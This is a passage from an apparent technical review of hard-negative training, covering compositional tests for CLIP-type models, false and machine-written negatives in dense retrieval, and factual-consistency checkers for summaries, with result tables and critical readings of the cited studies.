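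Hsieh and colleagues trained their own versions of NegCLIP, each with one type of rule-based negative, to see how much of its gain would remain. They compared these with a CLIP model trained further on the same COCO captions but no altered ones. The table shows accuracy in percent when training and testing used the same type of alteration.

| Type of alteration | Rule-based test, ordinary captions only | Rule-based test, NegCLIP | SugarCrepe, ordinary captions only | SugarCrepe, NegCLIP |
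|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | 68.8 | 94.5 | 70.8 | 76.2 |
| Replace | 77.1 | 94.5 | 84.8 | 88.3 |
| Negate (SugarCrepe: add) | 61.2 | 99.5 | 85.6 | 85.8 |

Training on swaps removed more than four fifths of the errors on rule-based swaps but less than a fifth of those on SugarCrepe's. (The last row is a looser comparison, since SugarCrepe has no negations. The word "not" would reveal the altered caption.)

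The original NegCLIP scored 75.3 percent on SugarCrepe's swaps, 12 points higher than CLIP without further training, which scored 63.3 percent. Further training on ordinary COCO captions accounts for 7.6 of those 12 points, perhaps partly because SugarCrepe also uses COCO pictures.

Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the NegCLIP models had learned to exploit artefacts. Some of the gain may also have been lost because ChatGPT often moves whole phrases, whereas the models had trained on simpler swaps.

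Winoground, an older test of 400 hand-made items, avoids the text-only factor by design. Each item has two pictures and two captions made of the same words, and each caption matches one of the pictures. A model that prefers one caption regardless of the picture always gets one of the two wrong. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Peleg, Singh and Hein, 2025) reports that CLIP chose correctly for both pictures in 31.2 percent of items and NegCLIP in 30.2 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent. So training on swapped captions brought no measurable gain on this test. But Winoground requires other skills, such as spotting small or blurred objects, which could hide an improvement in reading word order.

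### Correct captions in other words

SugarCrepe removes the clues that make an altered caption look odd, but every altered caption in it is still wrong, so a model could do well by preferring whichever caption looks unaltered. Testing for this requires hard positives, which are altered captions that still match the picture.

In *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) added a second correct caption to each of 56,191 items from earlier tests. For a picture with the caption "cutting board next to pan" and the false caption "cutting board far from pan", they added "cutting board near pan". When the false caption swapped words, they wrote the new caption by moving each noun together with its adjective, as in "the open door and the crouched cat". A model passes an item only if both correct captions score higher than the false one. People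 passed 97 percent of a sample of the items with replaced words and all of a sample of the items with swaps.

The next table gives the results for replaced words. SVLC and DAC-LLM are CLIP models that other researchers trained on captions with replaced words. DAC-LLM was also trained on several machine-written descriptions of each picture. The last column is calculated from the other two. Among the items where a model ranked the original caption above the false one, it gives the share where the model ranked the reworded caption below the false one.

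| Model | Original beats false caption | Both correct captions beat it | Rewordings rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6 | 46.8 | 24 |
| NegCLIP | 68.6 | 52.1 | 24 |
| SVLC | 76.6 | 44.5 | 42 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 48.9 | 44 |
| Kamath and colleagues, hard negatives only | 73.9 | 55.7 | 25 |
| Kamath and colleagues, with hard positives | 69.0 | 58.0 | 16 |
| Random ranking | 50.0 | 33.3 | 33 |
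| Strict rule "altered means wrong" | 100 | 50 | 50 |

On the two-caption test, DAC-LLM leads CLIP by 26 points. When the rewording is added, the lead shrinks to 2 points and SVLC falls below CLIP.

### Did the models learn that altered means wrong?

Kamath and colleagues argue that training on hard negatives teaches a model to detect whether a caption has been altered. Every altered caption in the training set is wrong, so a model can keep the loss low by giving high scores only to captions that roughly match the picture and look unaltered. Models trained on artificial errors in summaries can take a similar shortcut.

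The last row of the table shows the results expected from a model that followed this rule strictly. It would always rank the original first and order the two altered captions by chance, so it would reject half of the rewordings. SVLC and DAC-LLM come close to this, and reject more rewordings than a random ranking would. DAC-LLM's average scores are also consistent with this rule, at 0.160 for originals, 0.134 for false captions and 0.131 for correct rewordings.

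The other models fit the rule much less well. NegCLIP and the version that Kamath and colleagues trained on hard negatives alone reject rewordings about as often as plain CLIP, although they recognise more originals. On the swap items, every trained model in the table rejects 15 to 20 percent of rewordings, compared with 18 percent for plain CLIP. It is unclear why SVLC and DAC-LLM behave so differently from the others, since Kamath and colleagues' version was also trained on replaced words and followed SVLC's training procedure.

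Kamath and colleagues also argue that the sensitivity carries over from one kind of alteration to another. They measure it by how often a model ranks exactly one of the two correct captions above the false one. Models trained on replacements did this slightly more often than CLIP on swap items, at 23.2 percent compared with 21.7. Models trained on swaps did it less often than CLIP on replacement items, at 20.7 percent compared with 23.2.

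Some of the rewordings are also unusual English. More than a third of the relation items replace "in" with "within", giving captions such as "white horse within field". A model that had learned to score common phrasing higher would reject these even if it did not reject altered text in general. "Altered means wrong" therefore describes SVLC and DAC-LLM well on replaced words, but not hard-negative training in general.

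### What hard positives repair

Kamath and colleagues used the language model Llama 2 to reword 591,753 COCO captions without changing their meaning. They then trained CLIP on the originals, the rewordings and one false caption for each. For replaced words, this lowered the share of rejected rewordings to 16 percent, from 25 percent with hard negatives alone. Accuracy rose from 55.7 to 58.0 percent with all three captions but fell from 73.9 to 69.0 percent with two. For swapped words, three-caption accuracy barely changed, from 60.5 to 61.1 percent.

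The repair is incomplete because a picture's original caption is still always correct. The correct and false altered captions may also contain different traces of how they were made, since Llama 2 generated the correct ones and the procedure from CREPE generated the false ones.

The repair did not carry over well between types of alteration. A model trained only on swaps, with both hard positives and hard negatives, scored 51.6 percent on replacements, compared with 58.0 percent for the model trained on both types. A model trained with hard positives but no hard negatives learned that alterations never matter, and scored only 49.8 percent on replacements and 51.2 percent on swaps.

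### How CLIP-type models score on both tests

Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024), in *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset*, added a second correct caption to 4,757 SugarCrepe items. The language model Mistral 7B wrote these captions, and two experts corrected them. The new captions depart more freely from the originals than the one-word changes made by Kamath and colleagues. For example, "A tractor and two boats beside the water" becomes "Couple of boats and a tractor located next to the water". The model must again rank both correct captions above the false one. People score at least 96 percent on every part of the test.

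Peleg and colleagues tested several models on both versions and added their own, called CLIC. To train it, they join two unrelated pictures side by side and join a sentence from each caption. They make the false caption by swapping one word between the two sentences. One of the correct captions has the same sentences in reverse order, and two others use different sentences about the same pictures. The model therefore learns in training that some changes of order and wording don't make a caption wrong.

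| Model | Swaps, two captions | Swaps, three captions | Replacements, two captions | Replacements, three captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| CLIP | 62.7 | 45.7 | 80.0 | 69.5 |
| NegCLIP | 76.5 | 56.4 | 85.4 | 70.5 |
| DAC-LLM | 74.6 | 32.2 | 89.4 | 53.7 |
| CLIC | 72.6 | 61.5 | 84.8 | 76.0 |

DAC-LLM again does well with two captions and badly with three, falling to chance on swaps. NegCLIP beats CLIP in all four columns, so its training did teach it something about meaning. But on replaced relations, which the table averages with other replacements, Dumpala and colleagues found that NegCLIP scored 4 points above CLIP with two captions but 4 points below it with three. CLIC has the best three-caption scores in the table but not the best two-caption scores, and its training also improved retrieval.

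Researchers disagree about where in CLIP the remaining weakness lies. Dumpala and colleagues blame the text encoder, because CLIP did worse when they compared the captions only with each other. When the captions had swapped objects, its accuracy was 45 percent with the picture and 20 percent without. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) argues instead that each encoder captures structure, but that CLIP doesn't use it when matching pictures with text. Both could be right, since an embedding can contain information that cosine similarity does not reflect.

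These results apply to models that compare separate embeddings of picture and text, not to generative models such as GPT-4o, which process the two together. For CLIP-type models, size has helped unevenly. The largest model that Dumpala and colleagues tested had 2.5 billion parameters to CLIP's 151 million, and was trained on five times as much data. With three captions, it scored 57.4 percent on swapped attributes, 12 points above CLIP, but 45.6 percent on swapped objects, almost the same as CLIP. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still describes bag-of-words behaviour in large CLIP and SigLIP models. It also reports that after further training on artificial captions with negations, some models collapsed and matched queries to unrelated pictures.

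## Document search trained on retrieved and machine-written negatives

A dense retriever compares a search query with a passage of text the way CLIP compares a picture with a caption, by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. It embeds every passage in the collection in advance. When a query arrives, it embeds the query and returns the passages whose embeddings are most similar. It can therefore match "library opening hours" with "the doors open at nine", although they share no important words.

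The training data are queries, each with at least one passage that someone has marked as relevant. The loss is usually InfoNCE, with the same temperature-scaled score as in SimCLR. A collection can contain millions of passages, so developers have to choose a few as each query's negatives.

### From random passages to the retriever's own top results

Random passages are the easiest negatives because nearly all of them are about another subject. Passages that belong to other queries in the batch are about as easy but require less computation, since the encoder has already processed them.

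For harder negatives, developers take the passages that BM25 ranks highest and that nobody has marked as relevant. BM25 is a standard keyword-search formula that ranks passages by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. Using these negatives changes how much a shared keyword should add to a passage's score. Suppose that the rarest word in a query appears in 90 percent of relevant passages, 0.1 percent of random passages and 95 percent of BM25 negatives. With random negatives, finding the word in a passage adds log(0.90/0.001), or 6.8, to the ideal score. With BM25 negatives it adds log(0.90/0.95), which is slightly below zero, so the retriever has to rely on other features of the passage. BM25 negatives seldom include passages that are misleadingly close in meaning but use different words. *Remining Hard Negatives for Generative Pseudo Labeled Domain Adaptation* (2025)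 describes this as a bias towards exact term matching.

A method called ANCE fills this gap by taking negatives from the retriever's own results. At intervals during training, it re-encodes the collection with the current model and selects unlabelled passages that the model ranks near the top, so the negatives stay hard as the model improves.

Wischounig and colleagues compared these sources on MS MARCO, a large set of web-search queries. They measured MRR@10, which is the average across queries of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, counting 0 if none is in the top ten. Training with other queries' passages as negatives gave an MRR@10 of 0.261, compared with 0.299 for BM25 negatives and 0.330 for ANCE negatives.

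### Why better retrievers find more false negatives

The people who labelled MS MARCO saw only a few passages per query, which an existing search system had selected. Training treats every other passage in the collection as irrelevant.

Suppose that five passages in a collection of one million answer a query, but only one is labelled as an answer. A random negative then has a four in a million chance of being a false negative. If a mediocre retriever supplies its ten highest-ranked unlabelled passages as negatives, perhaps one is false. A perfect retriever would rank the four unlabelled answers first, so 40 percent of its ten negatives would be false. As the retriever improves, training more often penalises it for ranking correct answers highly.

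According to Wischounig and colleagues, the developers of RocketQA, an earlier retrieval system, estimated that 70 percent of the top-ranked unlabelled passages were in fact relevant.

Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, measured how common false negatives are in widely used training sets. They had a cheap language model, GPT-4o-mini, look for relevant passages among each query's mined negatives, then had the stronger GPT-4o check the flagged queries. By their counts, 67 percent of MS MARCO queries had at least one false negative, though their text gives a maximum of 56 percent. The rate was 33 percent for Natural Questions, a set of Google searches, and 6 percent for HotpotQA, whose questions require combining two passages.

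These rates are shares of queries, whereas RocketQA's 70 percent is a share of passages. Thakur and colleagues found that 58 percent of the affected queries had only one false negative and that fewer than 1 percent had eight or more. Since each MS MARCO query had about 25 mined negatives, at most about 8 percent of those negatives were false. RocketQA's figure is probably higher partly because false negatives are most common at the very top of the ranking.

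### Removing false negatives or relabelling them

RocketQA filtered its negatives with a cross-encoder, which reads the query and the passage together. This is more accurate than comparing embeddings but much slower. A filter that needs less compute discards any candidate whose score is too close to that of the labelled passage, for example above 95 percent of it. Thakur and colleagues object that a single threshold doesn't account for variation between examples. *ARHN* (2026), which uses openly available language models for relabelling, also lists methods that keep the negatives but change the loss so that a wrong label does less damage.

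Thakur and colleagues compared three ways of treating the false negatives they had found. They trained E5, a retriever with 110 million parameters, and a larger one based on the language model Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the average nDCG@10, which measures how many relevant passages appear in the first ten results and how high they rank. A perfect ranking scores 100.

| Treatment of false negatives | E5, all 16 test sets | E5, 7 unfamiliar sets | Qwen2.5-7B, all 16 | Qwen2.5-7B, 7 unfamiliar |
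|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them in | 50.8 | 42.5 | 50.4 | 44.1 |
| Discard the whole query | 50.6 | 42.3 | | |
| Remove them from the negatives | 51.1 | 43.1 | 50.2 | 43.3 |
| Relabel them as positives | 51.5 | 44.5 | 51.8 | 45.4 |

Removing the false negatives helped E5 a little but did not help the larger model. Most of the gain came from relabelling them as positives, so these extra positives seem to matter more than the cleaner negatives. *ReSa2* (Li et al., 2025) also suggests that removal alone brings limited gains. Its sampling method reduced false negatives by 69.1 percent compared with taking the top-ranked passages, but improved MRR@10 on MS MARCO passages by only 1.2 percent over the best earlier method.

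### Asking a language model to write the negatives

A language model can write negatives that resemble an answer but don't answer the query. This should avoid false negatives, and it can supply kinds of near miss that the collection lacks. *Modular Expert Merging for Biomedical Retrieval* (2026), for example, gives GPT-5 a query, its relevant passage and a mined negative, and tells it to keep the surface similarity while changing the meaning.

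Several groups report success with machine-written negatives. Pan et al. (2025), in *Negative Matters*, claim the best results on a standard set of embedding tests, using synthetic negatives at several levels of difficulty and a new way of computing embeddings. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SyNeg*, combined one generated negative per query with retrieved ones and raised the average scores of three small retrievers by 2.1 to 3.0 points. They measured these gains against the retrievers' published scores, so the gains include the effect of further training as well as that of the generated negatives.

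Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, made a more controlled comparison. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, as a retriever on four datasets, each with roughly 10,000 training queries: HotpotQA, Natural Questions, TriviaQA and a Chinese translation of MS MARCO. The mined negatives were the 15 unlabelled passages that BM25 ranked highest. A commercial language model wrote the generated negatives, first with the SyNeg prompt and then with the team's own structured prompt. The table gives nDCG@10.

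| Negatives for each query | MS MARCO (Chinese) | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 random | 66.48 | 54.49 | 76.70 | 53.56 |
| 15 mined | 68.82 | 55.88 | 77.15 | 56.75 |
| Up to 15 generated, SyNeg prompt | 0.00 | 6.82 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Up to 15 generated, structured prompt | 34.58 | 11.17 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 15 mined and 3 generated, SyNeg prompt | 69.31 | 55.39 | 74.33 | 53.16 |
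| Their full method, CausalNeg | 71.78 | 57.23 | 78.17 | 59.02 |

Training only on negatives from the SyNeg prompt gave almost no benefit on three of the four datasets. Adding three of these negatives to the 15 mined ones lowered the score on three datasets, and on TriviaQA the mixture did slightly worse than random passages. The paper gives only one score per setting, so the half-point changes on MS MARCO and HotpotQA may be noise, but the losses of 2.8 and 3.6 points on the other two datasets are less likely to be.

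### Generated passages that form their own clusters

To find out what was wrong with the generated negatives, Zhang and colleagues used an existing encoder to embed 2,000 queries from the Chinese MS MARCO and all their passages, then grouped nearby embeddings into clusters. About 24 percent of the generated negatives fell into clusters that contained nothing else. No other type of text formed clusters of its own.

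They describe the clusters as a random product of generation, because different queries were affected each time they repeated it. In three runs, 1,085 queries were affected at least once and 281 every time. If the runs were independent, only about 24 should have been affected every time. Some queries are evidently much more likely than others to produce such text.

Zhang and colleagues then had a language model compare the clustered negatives with the rest. It classified 88.8 percent of the clustered ones and 63.8 percent of the others as generic, encyclopaedic text. The others more often gave a specific wrong detail, such as a different person or date. So the clusters partly reflect poor content, and an encoder could separate these passages without detecting machine-written style.

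### How the generated negatives lost their influence

In InfoNCE, the gradient lowers each negative's score in proportion to the probability the model assigns to that negative. Zhang and colleagues tracked this weight while training on the mixture of 15 mined and three generated negatives. They also measured the direction and size of the gradients. A cosine of −1 in the table means that the gradients from the positive and the generated negatives point in exactly opposite directions.

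| Checkpoint | Weight of a generated negative | Ratio to a mined negative's weight | Cosine with the positive's gradient | Gradient size relative to mined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.058 | 1.34 | | |
| 10 | 0.047 | 1.10 | −0.73 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.037 | 1.28 | −0.65 | 1.02 |
| 30 | 0.005 | 0.25 | −0.53 | 1.22 |
| 50 | 0.001 | 0.08 | −0.42 | 1.32 |
| 80 | 0.00004 | 0.005 | −0.24 | 1.42 |

At first, a generated negative had slightly more weight than a mined one, but by checkpoint 80 it had about 1/200 the weight. At a temperature of 0.05, that ratio means the generated negative's cosine similarity to the query was about 0.27 lower than the mined negative's.

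Zhang and colleagues conclude that the retriever had learned to recognise machine-written text. On their account, the model took a shortcut, scoring passages by stylistic traces of their origin instead of by relevance. The gradients from the generated negatives then stayed large but no longer pointed towards better retrieval, which damaged the model.

### Did the retriever learn to recognise machine-written text?

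How strongly the collapse in the generated-only run supports this explanation depends on which other negatives were present. The run had no mined negatives, and the paper doesn't state whether training used other queries' passages as negatives. The paper's loss formula doesn't include them, but Zhang and colleagues trained with a software package called SWIFT, whose *Embedding Training* guide says it uses them by default.

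If they turned this setting off, every positive in the run came from the collection and every negative came from a language model. The retriever could then minimise its loss without using the query, by moving all human-written passages close to all queries. The test collections contain only human-written passages, so these would all score about the same and be ranked almost at random. A random ranking of 100,000 passages scores 0.00 to two decimal places, which is what Zhang and colleagues observed on two datasets. The shortcut would explain the collapse very well, but it depends on the run having no human-written negatives. We would therefore learn little from the collapse about ordinary training, where generated negatives are a small addition.

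If the setting was on, each query also had human-written negatives, which the retriever could not have distinguished from the positive by origin. It would still have had to match passages to queries, so the shortcut alone could not explain scores near zero.

An experiment in *Don't Retrieve, Generate* (Sinha, 2025) suggests how much the other passages in a batch matter. Sinha trained DistilBERT, a small encoder, on negatives generated by four language models, with a loss that also treats the other passages in each batch of 16 as negatives. With generated negatives, average nDCG@10 over ten test sets was between 24.7 and 31.4, compared with 35.9 for BM25 negatives and 36.6 for negatives selected by a neural model. The generated negatives were worse, but performance did not collapse. The model and data differ from those of Zhang and colleagues, so the comparison is only suggestive.

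There are other possible causes. Sinha found that his generated negatives had cosine similarities close to 1 with the relevant passages, and suspects that some were almost false negatives. Li and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the later paper, had already seen performance fall when they trained only on generated negatives. They attributed the drop to the difficulty of those negatives, which they thought produced strong, erratic gradients. Zhang and colleagues give no score for Qwen3-0.6B before training, so the near-zero results may mean that the model failed to learn rather than that it lost an ability it already had.

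The gradient evidence doesn't identify the cause either. Any negative loses weight once the model can easily reject it, whether by style or by correctly judging that a generic passage doesn't answer the query. Successful training would also produce the change in direction. The gradient of a cosine similarity with respect to the query's embedding depends on where the passage's embedding lies. As the embeddings of relevant passages and generated negatives move apart, their gradients stop being near opposites, whatever feature separates them.

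The reported gradient sizes are difficult to reconcile with the weights. A negative's contribution to the gradient is its weight multiplied by the gradient of its similarity score. For a generated negative to contribute 1.42 times as much as a mined one at checkpoint 80, its similarity score would have to be about 300 times as sensitive to changes in the model as the mined one's. Zhang and colleagues may have measured the gradients before multiplying by the weights, in which case the generated negatives were hardly affecting training by then. The paper also gives the weight ratio at checkpoint 10 as 1.10 in the table but 0.008 in a later comparison.

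Zhang and colleagues did not run a more direct test, which would be to have the same language model rewrite the relevant passages too. Whether a language model wrote a passage would then no longer predict its label, and if the shortcut was the problem, the harm should disappear. They also did not run a baseline given the passages but not the query, which would show how well the passages alone predict the label.

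### Breaking one requirement at a time

The first part of CausalNeg is the structured prompt, which has the language model list the requirements a passage must meet to answer the query and then write negatives that each violate exactly one. For the query "When does the town library open on Mondays?", a passage must concern the town library, Mondays and the opening time. One negative could give the museum's opening time on Mondays, another the library's opening time on Saturdays, and a third its closing time on Mondays. The prompt also includes three mined negatives, with the instruction to rewrite one of them where possible, keeping its style and noise.

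With this prompt, the share of generated negatives in separate clusters fell from 24 to 3 percent. Their average similarity to the query fell from 0.631 to 0.516, close to the 0.529 of mined negatives. Training on the generated negatives alone still failed completely on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Either the negatives kept traces of their origin that the clustering didn't detect, or something else caused the failure.

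### Making origin harder to predict from the score

The second part is an addition to the loss, meant to make it impossible to tell from a passage's similarity score whether a person or a machine wrote it. For each query, it converts the similarities of all 18 negatives into probabilities that sum to one. One term pushes the combined probability of the three generated negatives towards 3/18, their share of the negatives, which stops the model from giving them all very low scores.

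The other term maximises the entropy of the probabilities among the generated negatives. Entropy is highest when the probabilities are equal, which happens when the three passages are equally similar to the query, so the term pulls their scores together. Zhang and colleagues say instead that it spreads the passages over the whole range of similarities. If the term helps, it is probably for a different reason. The first term alone is enough to keep generated negatives about as hard as mined ones.

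They tested the two parts separately on TriviaQA.

| Negatives and loss | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| Mined only | 56.75 |
| Mined and generated, SyNeg prompt | 53.16 |
| The same, with the additional loss | 57.11 |
| Mined and generated, structured prompt | 57.61 |
| The same, with the additional loss | 59.02 |

Either part alone undid the harm but beat mined negatives by less than a point. Together they gained 2.3 points. Zhang and colleagues chose the settings of the additional loss on this same dataset, which may have slightly inflated the 2.3-point gain, though every setting they tried scored at least 57.69. With ten generated negatives per query instead of three, the score rose to 60.65.

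The additional loss helped, which is consistent with the idea that the model was rejecting generated passages too easily. The structured prompt, however, changes both the content and the style of the passages, so its benefit could come from better near misses, a less recognisable style, or both.

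## Checking summaries for factual errors after training on artificial ones

A program that summarises news articles can write a fluent sentence that the article does not support. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) reports such errors in 60 of 200 summaries written by the neural models of the time. A consistency checker is a classifier that takes an article and a summary and predicts whether the article supports everything in the summary. The intended concept is support by the article, so even a true statement is an error if the article does not support it.

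### The FactCC recipe

In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) tried to collect labels from paid online workers, but the workers disagreed too much, so the researchers trained their checker, FactCC, on artificial errors. They had found that summarisers most often get names, numbers and pronouns wrong, and they chose errors that imitate these mistakes.

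For each article, the program picks a random sentence and treats it as a one-sentence summary, which is correct because the article contains it. It then alters the sentence in the ways shown in the table, which uses an invented example.

| Change | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mayor Ann Lee says her library will open 60 hours a week. | Correct |
| Translation into another language and back | Mayor Ann Lee says that her library will be open for 60 hours each week. | Correct |
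| Name swapped for another in the article | Mayor Tom Reed says her library will open 60 hours a week. | False |
| Number swapped for another in the article | Mayor Ann Lee says her library will open 35 hours a week. | False |
| Pronoun swapped | Mayor Ann Lee says his library will open 60 hours a week. | False |
| Negation | Mayor Ann Lee says her library will not open 60 hours a week. | False |
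| Noise (a word repeated or dropped) | Mayor Ann Lee says says her library will open 60 hours a week. | Unchanged |

The recipe partly protects against shortcuts. The translated sentences are hard positives, and the program also makes false versions of them, so traces of translation occur under both labels. To imitate the flaws of machine-written text, the program adds noise to correct and false sentences alike, so the noise cancels out of the density ratio.

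The program replaces a name with any other name in the article, whether it belongs to a person, a place or an institution. In one of the paper's examples, it renames a football coach "Bordeaux". A classifier can reject that sentence without using the article.

Kryściński and colleagues trained BERT on about one million of these sentences, made from CNN/Daily Mail news articles. They tested the resulting model, FactCC, on 503 sentences that ten real summarisers had produced and the researchers had labelled themselves. FactCC reached a balanced accuracy of 74.2 percent. This measure averages the accuracy on correct sentences and the accuracy on false ones, so guessing gives 50 percent. BERT scored only about 52 percent when it was trained instead on human-labelled examples from two related tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and checking claims against evidence. Most of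 FactCC's mistakes involved summaries that violated common sense, which are errors that people spot easily but that are hard to produce with a rule.

### How real summaries go wrong

Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, compared artificial errors with those summarisers make. They used CNN/Daily Mail, whose summaries stay close to the wording of the article, and XSum, a collection of BBC articles that uses each article's opening sentence as the summary of the rest. Summarisers trained on XSum rephrase more freely and combine information from distant parts of the article.

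They sorted the errors by hand, according to whether each one concerned a name or quantity, an event, or some other noun phrase. They also recorded whether it muddled information from the article or added something new. (The two researchers agreed on which words were wrong only 74 percent of the time, so the counts are approximate.)

On XSum, 60 percent of the errors made by BART, a strong summariser of the time, were additions. On CNN/Daily Mail, only 14 percent of summaries contained an error, and most of those errors came from muddling an event while shortening or merging sentences. One summary said two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. FactCC's method for generating errors produces hardly any errors about events except by swapping pronouns.

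### High scores on artificial errors, low scores on real ones

Goyal and Durrett then trained classifiers on two kinds of artificial error. They generated the first kind with FactCC's method. For the second, they had a paraphrasing model rewrite each reference summary and used the model's tenth-best paraphrase as a negative, assuming it would probably contain a mistake.

Goyal and Durrett tried three classifiers on each kind. The first classifies a summary as a whole. The other two check every grammatical link between two words, such as a verb and its subject, and reject the summary if any link lacks support. One of these is trained on labels for individual links, and the other only on labels for whole summaries. The table gives the range of balanced accuracy over the three classifiers, in percent. For artificial errors, they made separate training sets from CNN/Daily Mail and XSum and tested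 each classifier on real summaries from the collection used to train it.

| Training data | New artificial errors of the same kind | Real CNN/Daily Mail summaries | Real XSum summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC recipe | 94.3–96.4 | 72.3–76.7 | 50.9–53.6 |
| Tenth-best paraphrases | 91.2–97.9 | 64.4–72.1 | 51.6–54.2 |
| 2,000 XSum summaries labelled by people | | 55.9 (best) | 65.6–78.7 |

A developer who tested only on artificial errors would have concluded that all the checkers worked well. The artificial test was also a poor guide during training. On CNN/Daily Mail, the score on artificial errors rose steadily while the score on real summaries jumped up and down from one checkpoint to the next.

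Goyal and Durrett attribute the near-chance results on XSum to the mismatch between the types of error, but the positives may also contribute. The recipe treats XSum's reference summaries as correct. Goyal and Durrett cite an earlier finding that about 75 percent of them contain errors or unsupported information, because a BBC opening sentence often states facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. Unsupported additions are then common in both the positives and the negatives, so the ideal classifier gives them little weight, even though they are the most frequent kind of error on XSum.

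### Real errors from a single source

The last row of the table gives Goyal and Durrett's result with real errors. Their best classifier reached 78.7 percent on XSum after training on only 2,000 XSum summaries in which people had highlighted the unsupported words. The highlights mattered, since the classifier that judged summaries as a whole reached 65.6 percent.

On CNN/Daily Mail, however, the best of these classifiers scored 55.9 percent, about 21 points below the best one trained on artificial errors. So using natural errors from one source as negatives does not teach a model to check facts in general either. On XSum, a classifier can do well by flagging content that the article never mentions. That rule fails on a CNN/Daily Mail summary that uses only words from the article but combines its facts incorrectly.

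Part of the drop may come from a badly placed threshold. Errors are much more common in XSum summaries than in CNN/Daily Mail ones, so a classifier trained on XSum probably rejects too many CNN/Daily Mail summaries. Balanced accuracy would then be low even if the classifier ranked the summaries fairly well.

Within XSum, the labels did carry over from one summariser to another. Goyal and Durrett tested classifiers on the output of four summarisers, and for each one they compared training with and without that summariser's own output. Leaving it out changed accuracy by less than three points in either direction. What the classifiers learned seems to depend more on the collection the summarisers were trained on than on the individual summariser.

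### Falsesum and the test without the article

One way to improve artificial errors is to have a model write them under tighter control. *FALSESUM* (Utama, Bambrick and colleagues, 2022) starts from human-written CNN/Daily Mail summaries. It lists the actions, people and things in the article and summary, then blanks out parts of the summary. During training, a text generator learns to restore the original summary. To make a negative, the program removes the right pieces from the list, so the generator has to fill the blanks with wrong pieces from the article. A control code can instead make the generator invent something. In one example, "Two Pennsylvania judges plead guilty to federal fraud charges" became "Many of the children face federal fraud charges".

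Utama and colleagues checked for surface cues with a blind baseline that saw the summaries but not the articles. It labelled 82.2 percent of FactCC's examples correctly and 69.4 percent of Falsesum's. Guessing would get about 50 percent right on either dataset, so Falsesum's sentences still contain clues, though fewer than FactCC's, which evidently had plenty despite its precautions. Some of the baseline's accuracy may not come from artefacts of the rewriting. For example, a summary saying that children face federal fraud charges is unlikely to be true whatever the article says, and a classifier can reject it as implausible, but one that relies on plausibility will miss believable errors.

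The rewriting also produces false negatives. Utama and colleagues read 200 of the altered summaries and found that 14 percent of those with rearranged information and 19 percent of those with invented information were not actually false. Sometimes the generator guessed the missing words correctly.

The researchers then added 100,000 of either FactCC's or Falsesum's examples to a standard collection of sentence pairs and trained the same classifier on each mixture. Its average score on four sets of human-labelled summaries was 51.4 percent with nothing added, 69.0 with FactCC's examples and 74.2 with Falsesum's. Leaving out Falsesum's rearranged errors lowered the score by 5.0 points, and leaving out its invented ones lowered it by 2.2. The larger drop for rearranged errors fits Goyal and Durrett's counts, since most of the test summaries came from models trained on CNN/Daily Mail, and those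 models rarely invent things.

The FactCC-trained classifier also learned to treat copied wording as a sign that a summary was correct. It labeled most summaries "correct" when nearly all their words came from the article, and its balanced accuracy on these summaries fell to about 50 percent. Training on Falsesum's examples reduced this tendency.

### TrueTeacher's real summaries with machine-made labels

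Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023), in *TrueTeacher*, used summaries written by models instead of inserting errors into existing ones. They trained five summarisers of different sizes, used each to summarise the CNN/Daily Mail articles, and had a language model with 540 billion parameters label whether each summary agreed with its article. This produced 1.4 million labelled summaries. Specialists checked 100 of them and found that 89 of the labels were right.

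In one example, an article describes a fire engine that sank into a sinkhole after its crew drove to a flooded neighbourhood. A real summariser wrote that the sinking fire engine had caused the flooding. A program that swaps names and numbers would not produce that mistake. Falsesum's version says that water nearly swallowed the fire engine, which is hardly an error, since the article calls the sinkhole waterlogged.

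Correct and false summaries come from the same summarisers, so a classifier cannot tell them apart just by detecting that a summary is machine-written. It could still improve its guesses by recognising the style of a weak summariser, because the labelling model judged 68 percent of the smallest summariser's output false but only 14 percent of the largest one's.

To compare the methods under equal conditions, Gekhman and colleagues trained the same 11-billion-parameter model on 100,000 examples from each, all based on CNN/Daily Mail articles. They also combined each set with ANLI, a collection of difficult examples for judging whether a passage supports a statement. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, in percent. This area is the probability that the model scores a random correct summary higher than a random false one. It does not depend on a threshold, and guessing gives 50.

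| Examples | CNN/Daily Mail tests, alone | CNN/Daily Mail tests, with ANLI | XSum tests, alone | XSum tests, with ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No summaries | | 81.1 | | 85.0 |
| FactCC | 81.2 | 84.2 | 65.1 | 81.3 |
| Falsesum | 87.2 | 87.8 | 69.7 | 75.4 |
| TrueTeacher | 86.2 | 87.9 | 85.7 | 86.0 |

On articles like those in training, Falsesum was as good as TrueTeacher. On XSum, training with artificial errors from either Falsesum or FactCC gave a worse model than training on ANLI alone. Falsesum's errors are more natural than FactCC's crude ones, but they lowered the combined score further. The unsupported BBC summaries cannot explain FactCC's poor result, because its positives here were sentences from the articles or paraphrases of them. The mismatch between artificial and real summaries must explain much of it.

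TrueTeacher performed well on XSum, which Gekhman and colleagues take as evidence that it generalises to new domains. But they had trained all five of their summarisers on XSum, so the classifier's training data already included summaries in that style, and probably their typical errors, even though the test articles were new. Labels also transferred well between XSum summarisers in Goyal and Durrett's experiment, so the result is weaker evidence of generalisation than it appears.

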